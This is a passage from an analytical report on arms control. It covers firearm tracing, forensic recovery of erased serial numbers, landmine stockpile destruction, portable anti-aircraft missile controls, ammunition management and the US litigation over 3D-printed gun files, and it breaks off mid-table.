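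Real traces are less uniform than this because failures cluster by country. A country that keeps good records is also likely to respond to tracing requests, so traces nearly always succeed through some countries and nearly always fail through others.

The best figures on the first step come from records of 27,805 weapons that UN agencies and their partners collected between 2000 and 2006. The Small Arms Survey (2009) found that only 6,945 of these weapons, or 25 per cent, were recorded in enough detail for someone to request a trace. The share was about 30 per cent in Kosovo, 25 per cent in Liberia and zero in the Republic of Congo, which had 1,308 weapons in the records. Even these figures overstate the share that could be traced, since they include some guns recorded with a serial number but no model.

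Nicolin and colleagues give a more recent estimate, from an expert interview, that 20 to 40 per cent of international trace requests identify the weapon incompletely or wrongly. That suggests a much better success rate, but it covers only guns that somebody had decided to trace. Most of the UN weapons came from disarmament programmes, whose staff were mainly trying to get guns away from fighters quickly.

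The UN has no comparable figure for completed traces. Under the UN's development goals, governments have agreed to report the share of seized guns whose illicit origin they have established, but many don't report it. Delegates were already complaining in 2010 that tracing data were scattered and unreliable, according to the United Nations' *Scattered, Fragmented Weapons-Tracing Data Hinders Effectiveness* (2010).

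Tracing can often identify a buyer when one legal system covers most of the supply chain, as in the United States. American manufacturers, importers and licensed dealers must keep records, and between 2017 and 2021 the federal firearms bureau identified a buyer for roughly three quarters of the 1.9 million or so guns it tried to trace. But this buyer is normally the first retail customer. If that person later sold the gun privately or had it stolen, the point of diversion may still be unknown.

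### Conflict Armament Research and the guns of war

Police usually trace guns to solve crimes, and governments at war have seldom traced captured weapons. Conflict Armament Research was founded in 2011 to do this work. Its investigators examine weapons that soldiers have captured, fighters have surrendered or insurgents still hold. They then send manufacturers and governments photographs, markings and details of the discovery, and allow 28 days for a reply, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Industry Cooperation in Arms Supply Tracing*.

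Between 2015 and 2019 the group sent 3,087 trace requests and received 1,238 formal responses, a rate of 40 per cent. Seven European states answered more than 95 per cent of the time. The International Tracing Instrument commits governments to answer each other, not a private organisation, so the response rate does not measure compliance with it. A response also does not necessarily complete a trace. Some replies contained no useful information. Most gave enough for the investigation to continue, and about a quarter of these led to a request to somebody further along the supply chain.

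Many other traces failed because records were missing. In 30 per cent of attempted traces, the holder no longer existed, had destroyed or discarded the records, or said that they had expired. The instrument's time limits for keeping records contribute to this. Conflict Armament Research established the date of manufacture for 2,578 recovered weapons and found that 71 per cent were more than 20 years old, the minimum period for keeping export records. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because an army may export a rifle long after it was made, so the export record can be newer than the rifle. But 64 per cent were also older than the 30-year minimum for manufacturing records, which are as old as the weapons. The Arms Trade Treaty requires its members to keep records for only ten years.

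When records are missing, investigators can compare a weapon with others in the group's database. WCO News, the magazine of the World Customs Organization, described this as the second of the group's two basic methods. If a rifle seized from a smuggler's boat is from the same batch as one seized from a militia, investigators may be able to infer a common supplier even if no government answers.

Completed traces have often led to governments, some of which deliberately supplied armed groups. The group's study of Islamic State covered more than 40,000 items recovered between 2014 and 2017. The United States and Saudi Arabia had bought some of these in eastern Europe, although both had promised the producing countries not to pass the weapons on without permission. Three years of fieldwork on South Sudan's civil war showed that neighbouring states had acted as intermediaries for military equipment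 that reached all sides. Uganda bought arms in Europe in its own name, and some ended up in South Sudan, which was under an EU arms embargo.

Other governments lost control of their guns. In *Point-Blank* (2025), Conflict Armament Research examined weapons seized from jihadist groups in the central Sahel between 2015 and 2023. At least a fifth had come from the custody of eight North and West African states. The groups mostly took weapons locally, as other armed groups in the region did, and had no special foreign supplier. For years before they took over Afghanistan in 2021, the Taliban had been obtaining weapons issued to government forces.

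These findings are better evidence of how diversion happens than of how often it happens. Investigators can examine only the weapons that governments and armed groups let them see. A government may be more willing to show them weapons that implicate a hostile neighbour than weapons stolen from its own barracks. Traces also succeed more often for guns from countries that keep good records, so European exports are probably easier to find in the data than exports from more secretive producers.

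### Erased serial numbers

Many traffickers remove serial numbers to prevent tracing. In *Obliterated Firearms Markings Documented in an African Country*, Henwood (2023) studied 126 firearms, mostly Kalashnikov types, that Conflict Armament Research had documented over ten years in an unnamed African country. Henwood used the scratches to work out what tool had removed each mark and in which direction it had moved. The scratches also provided a clue to the trafficking network, because many of the guns appeared to have been altered in the same workshop, or at least by people following the same instructions.

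The people who erased the numbers apparently wanted to hide the guns' origin while keeping them saleable. They seemed to know little about forensic science, because many of the numbers were probably recoverable. The group has also found erased marks on weapons that Bahrain seized between 2013 and 2018, where they were one of three common features, along with links to cargoes intercepted at sea.

A newer study by Conflict Armament Research and the UN disarmament office confirmed that the serial number is the mark people usually try to remove. Criminals and fighters seldom remove every mark. Henwood presented this work to the UN's technical expert group in June 2026 and explained why some numbers can be recovered, according to the UN's automatic transcript. Steel and aluminium consist of regularly arranged crystals. Stamping a number compresses the crystals to some depth below the visible mark.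 So does dot peening, in which a pin punches the number as a series of small dots. If someone files the surface smooth, the compressed metal often remains, and a laboratory can make the number reappear with acid or detect it magnetically.

Lasers burn the surface without compressing the metal underneath, so filing off a laser mark usually leaves little to recover. Many laboratories told researchers that they no longer try. IANSA's *Emerging Technologies Affecting Small Arms and Light Weapons Controls* (2026) notes that polishing and microscopy can sometimes reveal an erased laser engraving. But manufacturers are using lasers more, because they are faster, cheaper and easier to maintain than stamping equipment.

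Lasers also make it easier for poorer countries to add import marks. A laser can mark a fully assembled gun, including places a stamp cannot reach, and the UN's regional centre for Latin America and the Caribbean provides laser marking equipment. The centre acknowledges that laser marks are harder to recover than stamped ones once erased. But an import mark that may later be erased is still better than none, especially as most countries in the region import their guns.

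As a compromise, Henwood proposes stamping or peening the serial number and letting manufacturers use lasers for the other marks. An investigator can often tell the model and calibre from the gun itself, but cannot work out a missing serial number. Australia supported the idea, saying it would not unduly burden industry. This looks like the most useful proposal from the meeting, because it protects the one mark that a trace depends on and changes little else in the factory.

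The right depth for the number is less settled. Brazil requires at least 0.1 millimetres, and the United States about 0.08. Forensic scientists used to assume that a stamp compressed the metal to six times the depth of the visible mark, but Henwood said this does not hold for the aluminium and zinc alloys in many modern guns. One minimum for all materials could therefore be too shallow for some. In another United Nations transcript, the chair summarised national practice as inconsistent and called for more discussion.

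The recovery method also matters in court. Acid removes layers of metal and can leave a gun so badly corroded by the time of a trial, a year or more later, that the defence's own expert cannot examine it. Henwood recommended trying magnetic methods first and using acid only if they fail.

### Plastic frames and guns with several numbers

The negotiators of 2005 had metal guns in mind. Many pistols now have lighter, cheaper polymer frames, but a serial number cut into plastic is easy to remove and sometimes impossible to recover. Most manufacturers have responded by marking metal instead. Some embed a small metal plate in the frame, as on the Glock 17. Others cut a window in the plastic to show a number on the metal part inside, as on the SIG Sauer P320.

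Both solutions have weaknesses. Removing the plate is supposed to destroy part of the frame, but on some models people have removed it without seriously damaging the gun. The number behind a window is easier to recover after an attempt to erase it, but it sits on an internal part, so an officer may not realise it is the number to trace. Plates and windows can also be too small to leave room for an import mark.

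Modular guns cause a different problem. Their owners can change the barrel, calibre and other major parts, often using parts from another manufacturer. An AR-15-type rifle has a receiver in two halves, each of which may carry a serial number. After a few exchanges, the rifle may have several mismatched serial numbers, only one of which appears in any official record. Two rifles of the same model may also look so different that an officer takes them for different models.

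Differences between national laws make this worse. If one country controls the upper half of the receiver and another controls the lower half, a buyer may be able to order the uncontrolled half from each and assemble a working rifle that has no recorded number. A buyer may also be able to do this with unfinished parts that the law does not yet count as gun parts. Guns 3D-printed at home may never have had a number.

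At the June 2026 meeting, some states wanted manufacturers to designate one main component on each model and only that component's number to go into national records. Participants also suggested that all companies making parts for the same model follow the same marking rules. They disagreed about marking other components. Nicolin and colleagues describe the case for recording every numbered part, which would let investigators trace each one separately. Interpol's tracing system already has a function for this. But police forces that struggle to record one number correctly may not do better with four. For many countries, a single clearly labelled main number is more realistic, though it loses some information about the other parts.

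The group will not meet again until 2028, and any agreement will take decades to have its full effect. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, wants digital records and tamper-resistant marks on all newly manufactured weapons, according to the United Nations' *Programme of Action on Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2026), a transcript of the June meeting's opening session. Most of the dated weapons in Conflict Armament Research's sample were more than 30 years old. If that remains typical, new marks will be rare among the guns investigators recover from wars until the 2050s. Better records would help sooner because they can also cover existing guns that are legally held. Australia made this argument when it opposed any attempt to re-mark hundreds of millions of existing firearms.

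### What a completed trace can achieve

IANSA's *Marking and Tracing* (2021) counts a trace as successful only if the authorities identify where and when the gun became illicit, act against those responsible and try to prevent it from happening again. Making that identification does not guarantee the other two steps, which depend on prosecutors and export officials.

Brazil is a good example of all three working together. Its police seize more than 100,000 firearms a year, many with erased serial numbers. Different laboratories had recovered the numbers of seemingly unrelated guns, and when the federal police combined the results, they noticed a rise in one Croatian brand across several states. The manufacturer helped them identify the importer in Paraguay, and investigators in both countries then identified the traffickers on each side of the border. A single trace would have shown only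 that one Croatian pistol had passed through Paraguay, which could have been the result of a theft.

Export officials can use traces to identify customers whose weapons are being diverted. If rifles sold to one army keep turning up with a militia in a neighboring country, the exporter can refuse the army's next order or ask for inspections after delivery. But a government can ignore this evidence if it values the customer or wanted the militia to have the rifles. Tracing therefore works best against diversion that the exporting government did not intend. It can embarrass those responsible for deliberate diversion, but the International Tracing Instrument provides no penalty.

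It is harder to show that traces have prevented later diversions. Conflict Armament Research says that several companies have restricted sales or taken other precautions after its investigations. One of its examples is a drone manufacturer that electronically blocked its products from flying in Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was using them to drop explosives. But the manufacturer had done this before it received Conflict Armament Research's request. Traffickers' removal of serial numbers is better evidence that tracing worries them, although it also shows that they have an easy way to respond.

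A trace begins after investigators have recovered a gun, so it cannot prevent that gun from being used. A reply that arrives months later also does nothing about the other guns from the same shipment. Even exposing a supplier may not put him out of business. The head of the Belgrade company that armed Liberia spent nearly ten years on a UN travel ban list. In 2017, after the ban had ended, the US Treasury sanctioned him and described him as one of the biggest arms dealers in the Balkans.

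## Destroying and guarding weapon stockpiles

Governments can also destroy weapons or guard them better before they leak from government depots. The landmine treaty requires its members to destroy their stockpiles. Armies intend to keep their anti-aircraft missiles and ammunition, so the rules on those cover who may buy them and how to store and count them.

### Destroying mines within four years

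By late 2025, 94 of the Mine Ban Treaty's 166 members had declared their stocks destroyed, a total of more than 55 million mines, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Another 67 had confirmed that they never owned any, apart from some for training. Greece and Ukraine had missed their four-year deadlines, and three Pacific island states had yet to file their first reports.

Under the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, a government declares the mines it has destroyed in its annual report to the UN. The president of the treaty's yearly meeting compares these reports with earlier ones and asks about delays. Some governments also invite diplomats and campaigners to watch the last mines being destroyed. None of this proves that a government has declared every mine it owns. In 2019 the Gambia found 3,000 mines it had not known about. By June 2025 it had still not told the other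 members what it had done with them, according to the convention's *Preliminary Observations on Stockpile Destruction and the Retention of Anti-Personnel Mines* (2025).

Yemen is a worse case. It declared in 2002 that it had destroyed its stock of mines, but its Republican Guard laid mines near Sana'a in 2011, and the government later admitted the breach. Either somebody had kept mines back or the army had acquired more, and neither had appeared in the reports.

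### Greece and Ukraine

Greece had until 1 March 2008 to destroy nearly 1.57 million mines. It hired a private Bulgarian company, but in October 2014 an explosion at the company's plant killed 15 people. The plant lost its licence, and four years later Bulgaria sent 190,570 mines back, according to Shephard Media's *Bulgaria sends 200,000 landmines back to Greece*. Destruction resumed in July 2023 at a plant in Croatia. The Hellenic Republic's *Statement on Stockpile Destruction* (2025) reports that 179,834 mines remain and that Greece expects to finish in March 2027, nineteen years after the deadline.

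The other members also have to trust Greece's figures, since no inspector goes to the depot to count the mines. In December 2025 Greece told them that it had destroyed 160,579 mines since the restart, but its figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025 add up to 163,579. The difference is probably a slip. The treaty's president accepted that the delays had been beyond Greece's control, and Greece has faced no penalty.

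Ukraine had a much larger stock, about 6.8 million mines, and had destroyed just over half of them when Russia invaded in 2022 and the work stopped. Nearly all the rest are PFM mines, small plastic devices filled with liquid explosive. They are dangerous to dismantle and give off toxic fumes when they burn, so destroying them safely takes a special plant. Belarus had a similar stock and also missed its deadline, but it finished in 2017 after the European Union paid for the work.

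Ukraine has declared the same stockpile of 3,364,433 mines every year since 2020. It says it cannot check the number because Russia has bombed some depots and occupies the land around others. The true figure could be much lower.

Some of these mines may already be in use. Russian forces drop PFM mines from small drones, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Stockpile Destruction and Mines Retained to the Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) notes that nobody can tell whether they come from Russian stocks or captured Ukrainian ones. Ukraine reportedly fired the same type of mine into Izium in 2022. In December 2025, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL, 2025) asked Ukraine to account for its remaining mines and keep them off the battlefield. If Ukraine had met its 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpile, neither army could have used mines from it, though Russia would still have had its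 own PFM mines.

### Mines kept for training

The treaty lets members keep some live mines to develop and teach methods of detection, clearance and destruction. The treaty text on the website of UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, limits them to the "minimum number absolutely necessary". It sets no figure, so each government decides what is necessary.

In mid-2025, the treaty's president counted 115,078 mines kept for training in 60 countries. Many of the reports behind that total are old, as 18 of the 60 governments had given no update for at least two years and Djibouti's last figure dates from 2005. Yemen's government does not know what happened to its training mines because the Houthi movement controls the capital.

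Finland kept 15,509 mines at the end of 2024 and had used 82 that year, a rate at which they would have lasted 189 years. Bangladesh keeps 12,050 and has reported using none since 2013, while Sri Lanka has cut its holding from 21,153 to 6,121. The ICBL argues that keeping mines for long periods without using them could amount to stockpiling, which the treaty forbids. The argument is persuasive, since a hundred members manage without any live mines. Iraq has agreed to train its clearance teams with inert models, and Japan is replacing some live mines with simulated ones. Testing a new detector may require live mines, but it seems unlikely to require 15,000.

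Still, the exception has done little harm so far. The mines members keep for training equal about 0.2 per cent of those they have destroyed. Finland has been free to lay its training mines since it left the treaty, but they add little to the million it plans to buy.

### What 55 million destroyed mines are worth

Destroying 55 million mines prevented fewer than 55 million explosions, because armies never lay most of the mines they store and they scrap old munitions anyway. Russia, China and the United States have all destroyed mines without joining the treaty. Measuring the deadline's effect would require knowing how many mines the treaty's members would have scrapped without it.

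The obvious comparison is with states outside the treaty, but data on their stockpiles are poor. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines estimated their combined stocks at 160 million mines in 1999 and thinks they may now be below 50 million. Nearly all of this apparent reduction, which looks larger than the one treaty members achieved, comes from a revised figure for China. The Campaign had put China's stock at 110 million, but in 2014 China said it had fewer than five million. It is unclear how China counted, and it may have treated a container of many scatterable mines as a single item.

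Finland is a better example of what destruction achieves. It had destroyed about a million mines by 2015, and replacing them will cost €100 million. A rich country with an arms industry can reverse its decision, but this takes time and a public vote to fund it. Until then, nobody can steal the mines or lay them in a panic.

Myanmar kept its mines, and its opponents have captured some of them from the army. Mine Free Myanmar, a group whose work the Campaign cites, searched media reports and photographs from January 2022 to September 2025 and found more than 60 cases of this. The search was not exhaustive and identified only hundreds of mines, but the Campaign believes the armed groups now hold a very large quantity.

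### Missiles that can bring down an airliner

A portable anti-aircraft missile comes in a tube about a metre and a half long, which one person can fire from the shoulder. Most types home in on the heat of an aircraft's engines. They can reach a few kilometres up, high enough to hit an airliner taking off or landing. In November 2002 attackers fired two at an Israeli charter jet leaving Mombasa, Kenya, with more than 250 people on board, but both missed. The US State Department has counted about 40 civilian aircraft hit by these missiles since the 1970s, with more than 800 deaths.

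In 2001 the United States refused to accept a UN ban on arming non-state groups. In December 2003, a year after the Mombasa attack, the United States and Russia both accepted such a ban for shoulder-fired missiles in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group. In 2005 the two governments also agreed to share information on their missile sales and destroy surplus stock.

Both had airlines and passengers to protect. Gun owners had no reason to object, because civilians don't use guided missiles for hunting or target shooting. Governments also had little to lose from a ban, since few countries made the missiles and armies held almost all of them.

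The United States had also learned how hard it was to get such missiles back. In the 1980s the CIA gave Afghan rebels about 2,300 Stinger missiles to use against Soviet aircraft. In *Ghost Wars* (2004), the journalist Steve Coll reports that about 600 were still missing in 1996, and that the agency was paying between $80,000 and $150,000 to buy each one back.

Under the Wassenaar rules, governments may export portable missiles only to other governments or their authorised agents, and senior officials must approve each sale. The buyer promises not to pass the missiles on without permission and to report any loss or theft. It must also count its missiles at least once a month.

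To fire the missile, a soldier attaches a gripstock, a reusable handle with a trigger. The storage rules suggest keeping missiles and gripstocks far enough apart that a break-in at one site does not endanger the other, since a thief who takes only the missiles will find them difficult to launch. The rules also suggest constant surveillance and letting nobody enter a store alone.

These rules are only politically binding, and China is not a member of Wassenaar. Even so, the war in Syria suggests that they influenced American conduct. The United States helped to supply Syrian rebels with anti-tank missiles but withheld anti-aircraft missiles, and it pressed its Gulf allies to do the same. Some rebels still obtained Chinese-made FN-6 missiles, reportedly through Qatar, which is also not a member. American officials may have been thinking more of airliners and the Stingers than of the 2003 text,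 but both the rule and their own interest favored withholding anti-aircraft missiles.

Russia's record is more doubtful. In June 2014, separatists whom Russia was arming in eastern Ukraine shot down a Ukrainian military transport plane near Luhansk, killing all 49 people on board. The separatists had also captured Ukrainian weapons, so the missile may not have come from Russia.

Since 2003 the State Department has also paid other governments to destroy missiles they do not need, and has sometimes bought missiles from private holders. The department put the total removed at about 32,500 in 2011 and at around 40,000 in later statements. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the world's armies held between 500,000 and 750,000 missiles. The programme has therefore removed about 5 to 8 per cent of that number. It may have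 reduced the danger by more than that, since it concentrates on badly guarded stocks.

But the programme depends on governments agreeing to take part. Nicaragua destroyed about half of its roughly 2,000 Soviet-made missiles and then stopped, because many of its legislators did not want to disarm while neighbouring Honduras kept its warplanes.

### Libya in 2011

Libya had bought more portable missiles than any other country that did not make its own. Most were Soviet types from the 1970s and 1980s, sold long before the Wassenaar rules existed. When the Gaddafi government lost control of its territory in 2011, guards abandoned the depots, and rebels, looters and smugglers took what they wanted.

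In April 2011 General Carter Ham, the head of US Africa Command, told the Senate that Libya might have had as many as 20,000 portable missiles. The United States sent specialists to search for them with Libyan teams. In February 2012 Andrew Shapiro, the State Department official in charge, said the teams had recovered or disabled about 5,000 missiles and components.

| What the figure describes | Estimate | Why it is uncertain |
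|---|---|---|
| Libya's stock before the war | up to 20,000 | Largely reflects decades of purchases, including missiles that Libya may have fired or scrapped |
| Recovered or disabled by early 2012 | about 5,000 | Includes components as well as whole missiles |
| Destroyed by NATO bombing | possibly thousands | Nobody could count what lay in the wrecked bunkers |
| Still with Libyan armed groups in 2014 | thousands | UN experts had little access to the groups' depots |
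| Countries that Libyan missiles had reached by 2014 | four, perhaps five | Includes only missiles that the experts could document |

Subtracting 5,000 from 20,000 does not give the number of missing missiles, because the two figures count different things and the bombing destroyed an unknown share. The missing missiles also may not all work. The battery that powers a missile before launch lasts less than a minute once activated and deteriorates with age, and many of Libya's missiles were more than 25 years old.

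The four countries in the table were Chad, Mali, Tunisia and Lebanon, and the possible fifth was the Central African Republic. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a Libyan missile brought down a passenger jet. The recovery effort may partly explain this, but so may old batteries and a lack of trained users. Libya's rifles and ammunition, which last longer and take less skill to use, spread much further. The same UN experts were investigating transfers of Libyan arms to more than a dozen countries.

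The guards had left, so better locks would not have changed much. Much the same had happened in Albania in 1997, when the state collapsed after a financial fraud and crowds took more than half a million weapons from army depots. Destroying surplus weapons beforehand is the only measure that works in such a collapse, but a government that fears an uprising is unlikely to give up weapons.

### Does anyone check the depots?

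The most detailed public test of a rule on guarding weapons comes from Ukraine. The United States requires countries that receive some sensitive weapons, including Stingers, to account for each one by serial number soon after delivery and every year after that. In *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024), the Pentagon's inspector general found that, as of June 2023, inventories were overdue for about $1.0 billion of the $1.7 billion worth of equipment, or 59 per cent. The share had fallen sharply since February, partly because Ukrainian soldiers had begun scanning barcodes near the front, where American staff could not go.

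An overdue inventory does not mean that a weapon is missing. The inspector general's evaluation did not cover diversion, so the findings show how well the two governments kept count in wartime, but not whether counting prevented theft. Record-keeping problems also predate the war. In 2004 the GAO found that the Pentagon had incomplete records of how many Stingers it had sold abroad and where they had gone.

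To test whether better guarding reduces theft, researchers would need reliable counts of losses at comparable depots with and without new fences, alarms and inventories. Few armies would publish such figures. Proper counting also uncovers old thefts, so a depot where it has just begun may look worse than one where nobody counts. Donors therefore mostly report what they paid for, such as the number of rebuilt storerooms.

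Conflict Armament Research found that jihadist groups in the central Sahel had obtained many weapons from state custody. This shows that guarding stockpiles matters, but the research does not identify which precautions would have kept those weapons in the depots.

### Ammunition

Fighters can use a rifle for decades, but they must keep replacing its ammunition. An automatic rifle can empty a 30-round magazine in about three seconds. A group of 500 fighters needs 60,000 cartridges, weighing about a tonne, to fill four magazines each. If the supply stops, the group's rifles soon become much less useful, however many it has. Controls on ammunition could therefore work within months, whereas controls on new rifles leave the old ones in use.

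Ammunition is also dangerous to the people who store it. Explosives and propellants deteriorate, and a fire in one store can set off the ammunition in others nearby. The Small Arms Survey has recorded more than 600 accidental explosions at munitions sites since 1979. One in Brazzaville, the capital of the Republic of Congo, killed nearly 300 people in 2012. The measures that prevent explosions also make theft harder to hide, because an army that tests its old shells has to know which shells it has and where they are.

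In 2023 governments at the UN agreed on the Global Framework for Through-life Conventional Ammunition Management, which covers everything from pistol cartridges to artillery shells. Under its 15 objectives and 85 measures, governments should mark ammunition and keep records of it, assess the risk of diversion before they export it, and move stores away from homes where they can. They should also identify surplus ammunition and dispose of it, preferably by destroying it. The framework is politically binding, and reporting is voluntary. The first full meeting to review progress is due in 2027, so it is too early to judge the results.

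The small arms programme is also moving towards controlling ammunition and securing stockpiles, though the United States long opposed including ammunition. IANSA's *Highlights from the Fourth Review Conference on the UN Programme of Action* (2026) lists both aims among the main themes of the 2024 outcome.

Ammunition will be much harder to guard than missiles. An army with 300 portable missiles can check every serial number monthly, but one with 30 million cartridges can only count crates, and an officer who sells a few thousand rounds can record them as fired in training. Factories mark cartridges by batch, if at all, and may sell a batch to several customers. Civilians in many countries also lawfully buy the same calibres, so a rule reserving them for governments would meet the opposition that defeated similar proposals for guns.

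The missile rules had none of these problems because they covered a small class of weapons that armies already held and did not want to share. Factory-made mines were also mostly held by governments, so a deadline for destroying them could work, but it did nothing about the devices that armed groups build themselves.

Governments may have agreed only on the cases they found easy, so a narrow rule might not work for a weapon they valued more. But timing mattered even for the same type of missile. Cambodia destroyed its 233 portable missiles in 2004, while they were still in army stores. In Libya, specialists had to search a country full of armed groups for similar missiles, and they never learned how many they had missed.

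## Computer files for 3D-printed guns

A computer file that directs a machine to make a gun part is harder to control than a rifle, which a government can count, guard and destroy. Anyone who has the file can copy it for free and send it abroad in seconds. Since 2013 American officials have tried to apply export and gun laws to such files, and a few other governments have made it a crime to possess them.

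A 3D printer follows a digital model to build an object in layers, usually from melted plastic. Most owners print toys, tools and spare parts. Printed gun parts are a particular problem in the United States because federal law treats only one part of a rifle, the receiver, as the gun. Judge Davis (2016), in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, explained that a buyer may need a background check for a receiver but can ordinarily buy the other parts anonymously. Federal law also lets people make a gun without a serial number for their own use. Someone who prints a receiver can therefore assemble a rifle without a dealer checking their identity.

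### From the first release to the 2018 settlement

Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation that promotes access to guns, began posting gun files online in 2012. In May 2013 it released the files for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. The organisation told Forbes that people had downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. Small Arms Defense Journal's *Defense Distributed* repeats the organisation's larger claim of "hundreds of thousands" of downloads within days. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) mentions millions of downloads, but that figure also covers a second release in 2018.

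All these numbers come from the publisher, and none is a count of guns. Many people probably downloaded the files out of curiosity or to make a political point and never printed anything. Still, a few hundred people keeping and sharing copies would have been enough to make the files impossible to recall.

On 8 May 2013, the State Department wrote to Defense Distributed asking it to take the files down. The department relied on the Arms Export Control Act, which requires exporters to get permission before sending weapons, or technical data about them, abroad. It argued that posting a file where foreigners could download it was an export. Americans could still lawfully print the pistol at home, so the dispute was about offering the files worldwide.

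Defense Distributed removed the files and asked for an official decision on each. The rules called for a preliminary response within ten working days, but the department took about two years to rule, and did so only after Defense Distributed sued it in 2015. According to Lawfare, the department decided that six of the original files were subject to export control.

Defense Distributed asked for an injunction that would let it publish the files while the case went on. The government replied that the files were the "functional equivalent" of weapons, and that terrorists, guerrillas or states under embargo could use them. In September 2016 the appeals court refused the injunction by two votes to one, without deciding whether the files were protected speech. Davis reasoned that wrongly refusing the injunction would limit Defense Distributed's rights only temporarily, whereas files posted during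 the case would stay online essentially forever, even if the government later won. This argument is strong for files that nobody has yet published, but much weaker for the Liberator, which was already on other websites.

In April 2018 the government was still defending its position in court, but later that month it reached a tentative settlement that gave Defense Distributed nearly everything it wanted. Under the terms, which became public on 10 July, the State Department would immediately exempt the files from control, begin making a permanent change to the rules, and confirm in a letter that the organisation could publish without limit.

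### The states sue, and the files move to the Commerce Department

The department issued the exemption and the letter on 27 July 2018. Three days later eight states and the District of Columbia sued, and eleven more states soon joined them. A federal judge in Seattle suspended the government's permission on 31 July, the day before Defense Distributed's announced release date. Defense Distributed later said it had posted the files as soon as the letter arrived.

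In November 2019 the same judge struck it down in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (Lasnik, 2019). For five years the government had warned that the files could help assassins and endanger aircraft. Lasnik found nothing in the settlement that disproved those warnings or explained why the government had changed its mind. The government argued that the guns gave the country no critical military advantage and were already commonly available. That may be a sensible military reason to stop worrying about small pistols, but it does not address the earlier concern about metal detectors at airports.

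The government then tried again through the normal rulemaking process. In January 2020 it published rules that moved most civilian-type guns and their technical data from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's looser export controls. The Commerce Department normally does not control published information, but it requires a licence to post a file online if the file is ready for a machine to make a complete gun, a frame or a receiver.

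States sued over this too, arguing that the move "would effectively deregulate" the files, according to *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation*, by the American gun control group Everytown. One worry was that the exception does not cover design files that still need converting before a printer can use them. In March 2020 a judge blocked the transfer of the files while letting the rest of the rules take effect.

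An appeals court lifted that order in April 2021. Judge Nelson (2021), in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the government's decisions to add items to the weapons list or remove them. Lasnik had read the same law as barring review only of additions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021), the Commerce Department's export control office, announced that the transfer had taken effect when the appeals court's decision became final on 26 May. Six years of litigation over federal control ended with a ruling on whether courts could review changes to the list, and no appeals court had decided whether the government may require a licence to publish a gun file.

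### Are gun files protected speech?

Without waiting for the federal government, New Jersey's attorney general threatened Defense Distributed with legal action in July 2018. In November the state made it a crime to distribute files for 3D-printed guns to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law also covered the USB drives and memory cards that Defense Distributed had been mailing to customers in the meantime. The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* reports that the state raised the offence to the second degree in 2022, which in New Jersey usually means five to ten years in prison.

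Defense Distributed argues that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *The Right to Code and Share Arms*, its lawyer Josh Blackman (2020) distinguishes sharing information from using it, and cites a Supreme Court decision that described creating and spreading information as speech. On this view, a state may punish someone for printing an illegal gun but may not stop people from sharing the design. Defense Distributed also argues that its files are like blueprints, because they do nothing until a person supplies a machine, material and judgement.

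In February 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the broad form of this argument. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote that code can be speech, but that the First Amendment does not cover code that only performs a function and that nobody uses or intends to use to express anything. She noted that robbing a bank may teach people how to rob banks, but it is still not speech. A court must consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what, if anything, the code conveys.

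Krause did not apply this test to the gun files, because the complaint said too little about them. Defense Distributed had grouped printable models with design files, legal texts and notes without explaining which of them New Jersey's law covered. It declined the trial court's offer to let it add details, presumably because a ruling that all code is speech would have been more useful to it than one about a few file formats. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier* presents the ruling as confirming that states may restrict the sharing of files designed for unlicensed printing. That goes further than the judgment, which left open whether a better-argued case could succeed. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law-journal comment, more cautiously describes the ruling as a new test and a new obstacle for Defense Distributed.

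The ruling conflicts with a decision from 2000 in which another appeals court held that the First Amendment covers the human-readable code of encryption software, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That court would consider what the code does only later, when weighing the government's reasons for the restriction. The order matters because the government has to justify its law once the First Amendment applies, though it can still win. In 2001 a third appeals court treated code that unlocked DVDs as speech but upheld the ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the code did.

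The same could happen with gun files. A model that an engineer studies, criticises and redesigns has a fair claim to be a form of communication. That claim is poor for a finished file that somebody sends straight to a printer, but the two are often versions of the same design. Blackman's distinction between sharing and use is also weaker when there are few steps between them. California's lawyers say that state prosecutors made a working handgun from one website's code "with a few simple keystrokes", according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Sues Florida Company Over ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprints*. That surely understates the work of assembling a gun, but Defense Distributed promotes its files as a way for ordinary people to arm themselves and then stresses in court how much effort they still require.

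In August 2026, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to take the case. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. The Court then requested a response, and the state filed one on 25 November, according to the Court's docket (*Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). As of early December, the Court had not said whether it would hear the case.

A second dispute concerns how far one state's law can reach. On 6 February 2026, California and the city of San Francisco sued a group of gun-file publishers called The Gatalog. In *City Attorney Chiu and Attorney General Bonta sue websites* (2026), the San Francisco City Attorney accused the group of promoting illegal gun use. The defendants in the California Attorney General's *The People of the State of California v. Gatalog Foundation Inc* include two Florida companies. One of them, CTRLPEW, responded with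 a civil rights suit against the California officials in a federal court in Florida, which it has since expanded in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026). *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing 3D Gun Speech* (2026), published by the pro-gun news site AmmoLand, argues that neither of the websites is hosted in California. California can reply that the publishers offer the files to its residents. If that is enough for California law to apply, anyone who publishes a gun file openly must obey the laws of the strictest state.

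### Publishers, hosts, owners and printers

A government that wants fewer printed guns can act at several points between the designer and the finished weapon.

| What the control acts on | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
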